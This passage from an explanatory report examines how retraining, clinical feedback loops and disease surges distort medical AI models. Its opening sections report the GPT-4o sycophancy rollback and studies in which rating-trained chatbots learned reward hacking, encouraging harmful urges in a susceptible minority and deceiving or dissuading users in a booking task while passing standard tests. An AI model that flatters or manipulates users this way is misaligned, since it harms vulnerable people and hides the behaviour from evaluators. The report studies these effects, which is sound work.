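Ratings also contributed to a failure in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that its answers pleased users at the expense of good advice. They validated doubts, fuelled anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

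OpenAI's update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. It is unclear how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI called this an early assessment and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data.

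The new version had done well in most of OpenAI's checks before release, but none of those checks tested specifically for sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, though its behaviour felt slightly off to some expert testers. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

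OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same risk applies to a depression chatbot, because a patient can rate a reply within seconds but may take weeks to recover. But OpenAI does not say which users gave the feedback, so the case is not evidence that a small group changed the model for everyone else.

Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond GPT-4o. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how models exploit flaws in their training rewards, explains that reward models can learn to score replies higher for mirroring the user's views. It also describes tests of twelve leading models in which several kinds of sycophancy grew stronger as the models became more capable.

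Nie and colleagues ran into a related problem in 2024–25, when the twelfth version of Meta's social chatbot fitted its reward model too closely. The reward model trained on user conversations scored the new version's replies above the old version's 70.7% of the time, but a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In a live test, a measure of active users' engagement with the chatbot fell by 2.9%. The team then aimed to keep such rates below 65%, and the next three versions did better. The team relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements and used thumbs-up reactions only to help select training examples, because it found data on users' behaviour noisy even after heavy filtering.

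### Harm limited to a susceptible minority

Training on ratings can also harm a small group of users while leaving the replies to everyone else mostly unchanged. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one set of conversations, these users told a therapy-style chatbot about urges such as drug use or violence, and some would reward the chatbot for encouraging the urge.

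When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible in this way, the chatbot still learned to encourage them while continuing to give the others appropriate advice. It could treat the two groups differently because each conversation came with background about the user, such as whether they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The researchers report the same result when the background did not include the fact that these users were gullible.

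The case for giving a model the user's age depends on the training target. If the target is a sound diagnosis, age lets the model treat adults and adolescents correctly. If the target is a user's rating, age could help the chatbot learn which harmful replies adolescents tend to like, and tests on adults might not reveal the problem. In the experiment where 2% of users were susceptible, the trained chatbot scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

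The safeguards that Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations, even when those examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. In a booking task, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings but began to talk users out of booking.

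These experiments show what training on ratings can do, but not how often it has these effects in practice. The chatbots were fairly small, other language models supplied the ratings, and the researchers deliberately made some simulated users reward harmful advice. Real adolescents may not rate replies this way, and a maker could give ratings less weight or not train on them at all.

GPT-4o and the chatbots in these experiments were not medical devices. No one has established whether data from out-of-label users have ever changed an authorised device. Wu and colleagues' review includes six retrained devices, but the source of the added data is unclear. To show such a change, a maker would need to identify the training records that came from out-of-label users, train versions of the device with and without them, and compare those versions on the same labelled patients.

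## What happens when a model's own advice shapes its training data?

In the irritability example, every training record was correct. Records can also become misleading because clinicians acted on the device's earlier advice. If the maker retrains the device on those records, the effects of the old version's advice carry over into the new one. This feedback loop can distort the records in two opposite ways.

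Suppose the depression chatbot wrongly alerts a clinician that a user is probably depressed. If the clinician trusts the alert and records depression, the false alarm enters the data as a correct alert. The opposite error can occur when the chatbot correctly warns that a user will be in hospital within a month unless his treatment changes. If the clinician changes the treatment and he stays well, the correct alert enters the data as a false alarm.

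The first loop mainly affects outcomes that depend on someone's judgement, such as a diagnosis of depression, while the second mainly affects predictions of future events. *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) points out that treatment cannot undo a diagnosis that was already true when the device assessed the patient.

### False alarms recorded as illness

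In an invented example of the first loop, 1,000 adults use a diagnostic device and 100 of them are ill. The device wrongly flags 10% of the 900 healthy people (its false-positive rate), and clinicians record half of these 90 false alarms as illness. If they also record every true case, the records contain 145 ill people, a prevalence of 14.5% instead of 10%. In general:

recorded prevalence = true prevalence + (1 − true prevalence) × false-positive rate × share of false alarms accepted

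The same device might have a false-positive rate of 30% in adolescents. The table compares 1,000 users from each group, assuming that the device flags 80% of the ill people in both.

| | Adults | Adolescents |
|---|---|---|
| People who are ill | 100 | 100 |
| False alarms | 90 | 270 |
| False alarms recorded as illness | 45 | 135 |
| Recorded prevalence | 14.5% | 23.5% |
| Alerts that were right | 47% | 23% |
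| Alerts that look right in the records | 74% | 61% |

The adolescents are no more likely to be ill than the adults, but in the records they are 1.6 times as likely. Giving the model the user's age solved the pooling problem but would not help here, because the next version could learn from the false diagnoses that adolescents are at higher risk and flag even more healthy ones. Without the age, pooling spreads the error to adults. If adolescents are 20% of users, recorded prevalence across all users is 16.3%, compared with 14.5% for adults alone.

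The records also make the device look more accurate than it is. They list 855 adults as healthy, and the device flagged only 45 of them, so its false-positive rate appears to be 5.3%. A maker that considers 10% acceptable might then lower the threshold to catch more illness. That would produce more false alarms, which would lead to more false diagnoses.

### Correct alerts recorded as wrong

For the second loop, suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 adults will deteriorate unless they get extra treatment. The device flags 80 of them, along with 90 people who would have stayed well, and treatment prevents half of the 80 events. The records then contain only 60 events, and 24% of the alerts appear correct, although 47% were correct. A model retrained on these records will underestimate the risk for the kind of patient its alerts helped.

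Both loops can affect the same device. A clinician who receives a warning of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, might diagnose it wrongly or prevent it from developing. With the numbers above, the 45 false diagnoses nearly offset the 40 prevented cases, leaving 105 recorded cases. That total is close to the 100 cases expected without the warnings, but 43% of the patients recorded as having sepsis never had it.

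Repeated updates can make a risk score swing back and forth. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of an event without treatment and a 10% risk with it, and doctors treat anyone whose estimated risk is at least 25%. The first version estimates 40%, so doctors treat the group and 10% have the event. If the maker trains the second version only on those records, it estimates 10%. Doctors then stop treating the group, and 40% have the event.

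Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020), in *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, show that successive scores can end in this kind of oscillation or settle at a value that predicts the risk after the treatment they prompt. They argue that neither is desirable. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, give an example of a score that settles. A patient's risk is 50% untreated and 10% treated, and doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score could settle at 30%. Doctors would then treat the patient less intensively than the untreated risk justifies, and the patient's actual risk would be 30%.

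A fall in measured accuracy after release is therefore hard to interpret. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate while its use harms patients, and that a decline in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping them. A maker that retrains whenever accuracy falls might be trying to fix a device that already works.

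### Simulated false alarms in intensive care

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a severe form of the first loop with models that predicted death, using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, doctors may switch to palliative care, and the patient may then die for lack of treatment. The death would be recorded accurately, but the prediction would have helped cause it. In the main simulation, the researchers relabelled every survivor wrongly predicted to die as a death, and repeatedly updated the models on the altered outcomes.

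A model updated every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996–97 and never changed, as long as its advice did not affect its training data. When the advice did affect the data, the unchanged model did better. The updated model's false-positive rate started at 20% and rose with each update. The researchers reset the threshold each time to hold the rate at 20%, but they had to use records the advice had altered, which counted many false alarms as correct.

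The AUC of a simple linear model stayed stable while its false alarms multiplied, because AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. Suppose three survivors score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, a patient who dies scores 0.60, and the threshold is 0.25. If an update adds 0.20 to every score, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the model now flags all three survivors instead of one.

The amount of unaffected data made a large difference. In one experiment, the false-positive rate of a model trained on only 100 original records rose from 20% to 45.6% after 30 new records. With 1,000 original records, the rate was still 19.2% after 20 new ones. In the yearly simulation, updating on the latest batch alone was the worst strategy, and keeping all the original data was among the best. Refitting on the past year's data also did badly, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting quickly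 to a change in the hospital's records system. A maker facing a new group of users might also want to adapt quickly.

False positives grew more slowly when the simulated clinicians followed the model only some of the time. Making the clinicians' trust fall as the model's false-positive rate rose also helped one type of model, but not another, a random forest. The researchers based trust on the false-positive rate among the original training patients. The random forest's threshold kept rising, which lowered that rate and increased trust while the model got worse for new patients.

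In a follow-up, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022) examined how a maker's choice of threshold and model size before release affects later performance. The threshold with the best initial score on a common measure of accuracy gave a false-positive rate of 19%. Accepting a slightly lower initial score reduced the rate to 9%, and the model performed better on average over the later years. When the initial false-positive rate was 20%, the larger models deteriorated much faster than the simplest one, but at 10% model size made no clear difference.

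This suggests that an out-of-label group with many false alarms could make updates riskier for a device that had been stable in adults. But neither paper simulated two groups with different error rates. Both also focused on the worst case, in which clinicians follow every false alarm and doing so always changes the outcome. The follow-up also warns that silent trials, in which a hospital runs a model without showing clinicians its predictions, cannot reveal a feedback loop because nobody acts on the predictions.

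### Simulated prevention in two hospital systems

Vaid and colleagues thought it unrealistic that clinicians would follow wrong predictions so rigidly, and simulated the second loop instead. They used data on about 130,000 critical-care admissions from the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and the Beth Israel Deaconess hospital in Boston. For the retraining test, they split the data into ten periods, trained a model on one period to predict death, and simulated its use in the next. They then changed the outcome from death to survival for a chosen share, from 5% to 75%, of the patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted. After each period they retrained the model and reset its threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

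The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time*, which summarises the version published in 2023. These appear to be relative losses, because specificity in the 2022 preprint fell from 0.44 to 0.27, or by 38.6%, when alerts had prevented only 5% of the correctly predicted deaths. The share of survivors with false alarms therefore rose from 56% to 73%.

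A likely reason is that the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the researchers had to set a threshold low enough to flag many more survivors. If a maker left the threshold unchanged, the model would produce fewer alerts and miss more patients.

The 39% loss should not be attributed to prevented deaths alone. To represent neglect, the simulation also changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients the model had correctly classified as low-risk. Such deaths are very hard to predict, so requiring the model to catch 90% of all deaths could lower its specificity considerably. Vaid and colleagues report that retraining impaired the model even with little or no neglect.

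They also found that one device can distort the training data for another. In the Mount Sinai data, 404 of 1,074 deaths followed soon after a kidney injury. If one model helps doctors prevent kidney injuries, some of those deaths will also be prevented, and a second model trained to predict death will learn from the altered records. In the published version of the study, the second model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity. Its maker might not know that the first model was in use.

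Older warning systems can have the same effect. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) used data from King's College Hospital in London to show that when researchers ignore the systems already in place, their evaluation of a new model can produce paradoxical results. Even the first version of a device may therefore have learned from outcomes that another system's advice had changed.

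### A working early-warning system in Toronto

The best field evidence comes from CHARTwatch, which has predicted deterioration in patients on the medical wards of St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto since October 2020. *From compute to care* describes a system that runs hourly, sends high-risk alerts to the phones of doctors and the nurse in charge, and shows each patient's risk group in the tool doctors use to organise their teams.

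In the research poster *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025) first followed 100 consecutive alerts, surveying clinicians at the time and reviewing patients' charts to estimate how often an alert had prevented deterioration. Clinicians described 36 of the alerts as expected, agreed with 30 and disagreed with 34. They were more likely to act when they agreed. Their trust was far from the complete trust assumed in the worst-case simulations.

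The team then simulated retraining, with alerts preventing 10%, 30% or 50% of the predicted events. The 10% setting best matched what they had observed on the wards. They estimate that the distortion would change CHARTwatch's AUC by less than 2% at each retraining, but that the losses would add up over time.

That is much smaller than the drop in Vaid and colleagues' preprint, where AUC fell by 9.5% (from 0.82 to 0.74) after one retraining with only 5% of deaths prevented. The assumption about neglect may explain part of the gap, and the two teams also used different patients and models. The Toronto result is reassuring about how well the model ranks patients, but false alarms can rise while AUC stays stable, as Adam and colleagues had found. The Toronto study also used real alerts and clinicians' responses but simulated the retraining, and no one can observe directly whether a patient would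 have deteriorated without an alert.

Avoiding retraining altogether can also hurt performance. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that predicts which emergency patients a hospital will admit, over a simulated period from 2018 to 2023. The original model had an average AUC of 0.875, and retraining it every six months raised this to 0.893. Retraining every three months did no better. The gain is about as large as the loss that Colacci and colleagues consider possible at a single retraining. The tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from the other, but a small distortion could cancel much of the benefit of an update.

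### Discarding suspect outcomes

A maker can leave out the records its device may have affected. In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation, the best practical method was to drop every new patient the model had flagged. This worked almost as well as removing exactly the altered records, which is possible only in a simulation. Dropping a random selection of the excess recorded deaths worked nearly as well, but dropping the cases the model was least confident about was less effective.

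The 2022 follow-up compared three more sophisticated methods for finding altered outcomes. They did poorly, and none did better than chance on a set of credit-risk data. Errors caused by a model are harder to find than random ones because they follow the model's pattern.

Discarding also removes the most informative patients. In the invented first-loop example, dropping everyone the device flagged would remove 80 of the 100 ill adolescents and keep only the 20 it missed. The maker can rely on its original training data for adults, but it may have no other data for adolescents, so discarding could leave the next version with few, unrepresentative examples of illness in that group.

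In the second loop, the suspect records are instead those of patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate. For CHARTwatch, Colacci and colleagues removed these records and concluded that doing so may help. In the invented prevention example, however, this rule would discard 90 false alarms along with the 40 prevented events. Only the 40 flagged patients who deteriorated would remain, and the next version could learn that patients like them always deteriorate.

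Vaid and colleagues tried removing patients whose care had changed because of a prediction, and tried adding an input recording whether clinicians had acted on one. Neither fully repaired the mortality model, whose specificity remained lower. Both remedies require a hospital to know when advice changed a patient's care. Vaid recommends in the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* that health systems promptly start tracking these patients. Tracking can be difficult when the advice reaches staff through several channels, as it does with CHARTwatch.

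Another option is to record a clinician's opinion before the model's prediction appears. Adam and colleagues suggest doing this for a random sample of patients, because doing it for everyone would disrupt care. For the depression chatbot, a clinician could assess some users before seeing the alert. This would keep the alert from influencing those diagnoses, and nobody would go without the advice. It would not solve the problem of prevented events, because the clinician would still treat the patient afterwards.

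### Withholding advice from some patients

To account for events prevented because doctors acted on a score, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose a holdout set, a randomly chosen group of patients for whom the device calculates no score. Doctors treat these patients as they would without the device, and the maker trains the next version on their outcomes. Using patients who received a score but no treatment is not enough, because doctors may have had reasons not to treat them.

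Their main example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin lowers the risk but has its own risks, so doctors use the score to decide who should take it. Doctors would allocate aspirin less accurately among women in the holdout set, who would therefore have a higher risk of pre-eclampsia. But if the set is too small, the next score will be inaccurate for everyone else.

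Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that not using a holdout set can be less ethical than using one, because the alternatives expose all patients to inaccurate scores. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the total harm with a well-chosen holdout set can grow in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the number of patients. With eight times as many patients, total harm would be about four times as high, compared with eight times as high if the average error per patient stayed constant.

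This argument is about totals, and it may not persuade someone whose alert the device withheld. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) notes that ethical, regulatory, clinical or operational considerations can rule out untreated holdout groups. Withholding warnings of self-harm from randomly chosen users of a depression chatbot would be especially hard to justify. It would also yield little information about a small group. If 2,000 people use the chatbot and 10% are adolescents, a 5% holdout would contain about ten adolescents.

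*Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) describes a way to estimate the effect of treatment without withholding any alerts. If the device alerts at 0.30, patients who score 0.29 and 0.31 should be very similar, but only those at 0.31 trigger an alert. A difference in their outcomes is evidence of the effect of the alert and the treatment. The method assumes that neither patients nor clinicians can adjust the inputs to move a score across the threshold. It is most informative about patients near the threshold and much less informative about those with the highest scores, whose outcomes treatment may have changed the most.

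## How does a disease surge change a model, during and after?

A disease surge can change a device's data within weeks. Most of the patients involved belong to the device's labelled population and are like those its maker tested it on, but more of them are ill, or they have an illness the maker had never seen.

A surge can change four things at once. The disease becomes more common. The mix of patients changes because hospitals cancel planned operations and some people stay away. Staff run different tests. If the disease is new, a familiar sign such as a fever may also mean something different. A correction for one of these changes may do nothing about the others.

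### When the disease becomes more common

In a hypothetical example, a device flags 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients. A surge raises the share of patients who are infected from 2% to 20%.

| Per 1,000 patients | 2% infected | 20% infected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 18 | 180 |
| False alarms | 98 | 80 |
| All alarms | 116 | 260 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 69% |
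| Infected patients missed | 2 | 20 |

The alarms are right more often during the surge, as in the earlier outbreak example. But staff handle more than twice as many alarms, and the device misses ten times as many infected patients.

If the device also reports a probability of infection, that figure is now too low. The maker can correct it by multiplying every patient's odds by 12.25, the same factor as before. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) derives this kind of correction, which assumes that infected and uninfected patients each get the same range of scores as their group did before the surge. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) gives the example of a cholera or hepatitis epidemic, in which a model trained when the disease was rare underestimates how many of the people tested are infected.

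The correction becomes harmful if the maker leaves it in place after the surge. Once the infection rate falls back to 2%, the model's odds for every patient are 12.25 times too high. A patient with a true risk of 5% gets a score of 39%. A device that alerts at a score of 25% will alert for anyone whose true risk is at least 2.6%, slightly above the 2% average.

To make the correction, the maker needs to know how common the disease has become, but early in a surge there may be few confirmed cases to count. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes a way to estimate this using only the model's new predictions and its known error rates. In the invented example, the device flags 90% of infected patients and 10% of uninfected patients. If it flags 26% of all patients, the infected share is (0.26 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%.

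The method fails if the error rates have changed. Suppose only 10% of patients are infected, but a second virus with similar symptoms has doubled the false-alarm rate to 20%. The device then flags 27% of patients, and the same formula gives an infected share of 21%, about twice the true figure.

### Sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals

A disease surge can quickly increase a model's alerts, as happened with the Epic Sepsis Model, a warning system that many US hospitals use. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, then counted alerts in four health systems from November 2019 to April 2020.

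In the three weeks after each hospital's first COVID-19 case, the number of patients fell by 35% compared with the three weeks before, from 10,159 to 6,634. Daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

Some of that rise came from a change in who was in hospital. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts would have been only 14% of the remaining patients. At least 410 more alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or whose COVID-19 resembled sepsis in the data the model used.

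Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so their study is good evidence of a heavier workload but not of a less accurate model. The extra alerts may often have been right. They note that more than a quarter of patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. But hospitals had designed many of their responses to these alerts for bacterial sepsis, and those responses may not have suited patients with a virus.

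Sepsis alerts remain a burden outside a surge. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems. The model's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, but it still produced many alerts, and only a small share were correct.

### When the predicted outcome becomes rarer

A recorded outcome can also become less common around the time of a surge. The US Veterans Health Administration uses a score to predict whether a patient will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied 27.8 million of these predictions for 7.2 million veterans. The share of veterans who had the outcome fell from 3.8% for the 2016 scores to 3.0% for the 2020 scores. Among the 10% with the highest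 scores, it fell from 18.3% to 14.3%.

Most of this drop occurred because the outcome became rarer. If the score had kept its 2016 sensitivity and false-positive rate, the share of flags that were correct would still have fallen to about 15%. This may be why Kolla and colleagues found that removing the inputs that had changed most, such as the number of clinic visits, did not reduce the decline. Recalibration would not have changed which veterans were in the top 10%, because it preserves their ranking.

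It is less clear how much of this the pandemic caused. The outcome rate had already fallen to 3.1% in the 90 days ending in March 2020, when the pandemic was only beginning in the United States. Some of the smaller fall afterwards may have happened because people avoided hospital, not because they were healthier.

### When staff measure different things

A model can also go wrong because doctors order different tests, even if the patients stay the same. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats a change in what staff record, and when, as a separate kind of shift. In an invented example, doctors normally order a blood-clot test only when they suspect a clot, and 30% of the patients they test have one. During a surge, they test every new patient, and 5% have a clot. A model that learned to treat the existence of a test result as a warning sign will now overestimate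 the risk.

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on this question from Toronto. The study used the records of 143,049 adults on general medical wards at seven hospitals to build a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. At one hospital, the number of heart failure tests changed in 2015 and the number of blood clot tests changed in 2018. Both changes produced a detectable shift in the data, and AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by about 0.12.

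By contrast, the researchers found no shift when they compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, but when they examined the data in 14-day windows, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. The Toronto result shows that a long average can hide a short surge, so a maker that compares one year with the next could miss it. Detection also depends on the type of detector.

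### When a disease is new

A new disease can change what an input implies. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a chest image that might once have meant bacterial pneumonia but could now mean COVID-19. The meaning can change again during the pandemic. A model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccines arrived would greatly overestimate the risk of death afterwards.

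*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar error at Northwell Health, a hospital group in New York. The paper's model predicted 28-day survival among patients admitted with COVID-19. About 23% of the patients in the early data died, compared with 11% of 25,677 later patients. The model's AUC was nearly the same in the early and later tests (0.77 and 0.76), but the average gap between predicted and observed risk rose from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points.

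A model's predictions can become wrong even when the death rate stays the same, so a maker that watches only the death rate would miss the problem. *Competing Risk Prediction of COVID-19 Hospital Mortality with Model Diagnostics* tested a model on 1,618 patients in Barcelona over three waves. About 20% of patients died in each wave, but the average predicted risk rose from 18.1% to 23.5%.

Diagnosis brings another difficulty because hospitals do not test everyone. In *Domain Shifts in Machine Learning Based Covid-19 Diagnosis From Blood Tests*, Roland, Böck and colleagues (2022) trained models in Linz, Austria, to detect COVID-19 from routine blood tests. The table shows how one model performed on three test sets.

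| Patients in the test set | Share with COVID-19 | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, including many from 2019 | 1% | 0.96 |
| Random patients tested for COVID-19 in 2020 | 8% | 0.92 |
| Patients tested in November and December 2020, after training ended | 32% | 0.81 |

The researchers think the first drop occurred because patients whom doctors suspect of having COVID-19 tend to have similar blood results, whether or not they are infected. The second drop suggests that the relationship between blood results and infection changed during 2020. A test on randomly chosen patients would have missed both problems.

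Uneven testing can also mislead a maker that wants to recalibrate its model. Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are infected, and the hospital tests the 300 with the clearest symptoms and finds 120 cases. If the maker uses the 40% positive rate among those tested, the model will give each patient about 2.7 times the correct odds of infection. If it counts all untested patients as uninfected, it will use a rate of 12%, and the model will give about half the correct odds.

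### Conditions may not return to normal

Restoring the old model once a surge ends may not be safe, because the old conditions may not come back. *Forecasting emergency department visits in the reference hospital of the Balearic Islands* (2026) tested patient-arrival forecasts from models trained before COVID-19. Their errors were considerably larger on data from after the pandemic period for every shift except the night shift. One type of model also needed the preceding year's data for training, but that year fell in the pandemic, so the researchers could not use it.

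The timing of other diseases can change as well. *Shifts in Pediatric Respiratory Virus Trends After the COVID‐19 Pandemic* studied children at a South Korean hospital over 12 years. Influenza remained less common after the pandemic, while respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of lung infections in young children, peaked in October 2022 and again in March and April 2023 instead of in winter. A model that uses the month to estimate a child's risk of RSV could have been wrong long after COVID-19 admissions fell.

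The 2025–26 influenza season would be a useful test of whether makers now handle surges better. *Influenza A/H3N2 epidemiology in England during the 2025 to 2026 season* describes a variant that rose from under 1% of H3N2 viruses in early July to 94% in Europe by mid-December. The variant differed from the vaccine strain, so a model that treats vaccination as strong protection might have underestimated some patients' risk. But most published evidence on medical models in a surge is still about COVID-19.

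### Four ways to respond

A maker or hospital can leave the model alone, switch it off, recalibrate it for a fixed period, or retrain it. The best choice depends on what has changed and how many reliable outcomes are available.

| Response | When it makes sense | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | Only prevalence has changed, and staff can handle the extra alarms | Predicted risks are wrong, or staff start ignoring alarms |
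| Switch it off | The signs may mean something new, and few outcomes are known | Patients lose the correct alarms too |
| Recalibrate for a fixed period | The model still ranks patients well, and some representative outcomes are available | The correction uses the wrong prevalence or outlasts the surge |
| Retrain | The meaning of the signs has changed for long enough to collect many outcomes | The model fits noise, forgets earlier patients or keeps the effects of the surge |

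At first, the only options may be to leave the model alone or switch it off. *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift* points out that nobody could foresee at the start of the pandemic how much the data would change, so developers could only adjust their models in retrospect. Leaving the model alone may do little harm if staff use it only to decide whom to see first and only prevalence has changed.

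A rise in prevalence alone is a poor reason to switch a device off. In the first invented example, switching it off at 2% prevalence would prevent 98 false alarms but lose 18 correct ones for every 1,000 patients. At 20% prevalence, it would prevent 80 false alarms but lose 180 correct ones. The case for switching it off is much stronger if the disease is new, because nobody then knows whether the device still catches 90% of infected patients. A hospital may also have too few staff to respond to the alarms, even if most are correct.

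A device can also stay on for some patients and not others. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis model that marks a patient as "indeterminate" instead of estimating their risk when their data look too unfamiliar. This would keep the alarms on for familiar patients, but it may not help when a new disease produces data that look ordinary but mean something different.

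Recalibration needs much less data than retraining. Levy and colleagues compared several kinds of update on the same 25,677 later patients. After every 500 new patients, they checked the model on the most recent 2,000 and updated it if the average gap between predicted and observed risk was above 3 percentage points.

| Update | Average gap (percentage points) | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 0.758 |
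| Multiply all odds by one factor | 2.1 | 0.753 |
| Also stretch or compress the range of risks | 1.6 | 0.755 |
| Re-estimate the weight of every input | 1.4 | 0.749 |

A single factor achieved about 93% of the improvement from re-estimating every weight. The researchers chose the second method because it needs fewer patients than re-estimation and keeps the same inputs. None of the updates improved the ranking of patients, so recalibration would be much less useful if a new disease had damaged the ranking.

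Early in a surge, a hospital will have far fewer than 2,000 outcomes. Suppose 40 of its first 200 patients have died. The death rate among similar patients is probably between about 14% and 26%, which is precise enough for a rough correction to every patient's predicted odds. But 40 deaths are too few to re-estimate the effects of the 91 inputs in a model like the one in Toronto. Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, warn that complex updates can fit noise. They argue that simple updates are often highly effective because medical data usually accumulate slowly.

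Waiting for outcomes also causes delay. For a model that predicts 28-day survival, outcomes are incomplete for patients from the last four weeks, and a wave can change a lot in that time. Feng and colleagues suggest tracking an earlier outcome, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. The hospital can then learn of a problem sooner, but the earlier outcome would not show how much to change the 30-day predictions.

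None of these studies tested a correction with an expiry date. The argument for one comes from the earlier arithmetic, in which a patient with a 5% risk was scored at 39% after the surge. A maker could set the correction to expire after, say, six weeks unless new outcomes justified renewing it. At the expiry date, the maker should measure the prevalence again, because it may not have returned to its old rate.

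Retraining helps most when the meaning of the inputs has changed. Subasri and colleagues simulated updates to the Toronto model from March 2019 to August 2020. Updating it when they detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals. Updates worked best when they were allowed every 120 days and used the previous 60 days of data. Training for longer caused overfitting and catastrophic forgetting.

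Drift-triggered updating reportedly raised AUC by 0.44 over the locked model during the pandemic, which is a surprisingly large gain. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the locked model must have scored 0.56 or less, which is close to chance. Yet the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the five groups of diagnoses for which the researchers give figures. The result supports updating the model, but the size of the gain needs confirmation. The data end in August 2020, so they do not show how the updated model would have performed after the pandemic.

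Retraining can also make part of a surge's effect on the model permanent. Suppose a maker trains a model on a year of data with equal numbers of patients each month, and 20% are infected in two months and 2% in the other ten, for an average of 5%. If the model has no input that reflects current prevalence, the odds of infection it predicts will be about 2.6 times too high in a normal month and 4.8 times too low in another surge of the same size. Training on only the latest data avoids this averaging but makes forgetting more likely, and in simulations by Adam and colleagues, it could also strengthen a feedback loop.

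### How a surge differs from a lasting group of new users

A temporary correction suits a surge because the labelled patients are the same people under changed conditions. Suppose a long lockdown raises the share of the chatbot's adult users who are depressed from 40% to 60%. The maker can multiply each user's estimated odds of depression by 2.25, then remove the correction when the share falls again.

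Now suppose there is no lockdown, but adolescents become a quarter of the users and stay. As before, 40% of adults are depressed, and 60% of the adolescents are. The overall share is 45%, so a maker that looked only at this figure would multiply everyone's odds by about 1.2. That would make the adults' odds too high and leave the adolescents' odds at about half the right level. The maker would also have no obvious date to remove the correction, because both groups would be using the chatbot at the same time.

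The Toronto study found a similar trade-off between types of hospital. The more data from community hospitals the researchers used to fine-tune the model, the worse it performed at academic hospitals. A hospital group could solve this by giving each type of hospital its own version of the model. The chatbot's maker could do the same for adolescents and adults only if it had reliable data on users' ages.

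A disease surge is also easier for the maker to recognise than out-of-label use. Public health agencies report outbreaks, and a hospital can compare the dates with changes in its own data, but no agency reports when teenagers start using their parents' accounts. Both changes could happen together if adolescents try the chatbot during a lockdown and keep using it afterwards. The maker could then remove the correction for adults on time and still be collecting the adolescents' conversations for its next update.

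## How can monitoring reveal a new group of users?

If adolescents start using the depression chatbot on their parents' accounts, its maker will have to notice the change in its own data. The maker has account details at sign-up and gets messages and chatbot scores once people start writing, but it may wait weeks for a diagnosis to compare with those scores.

| Signal | What it can show | What it can miss | When it is available |
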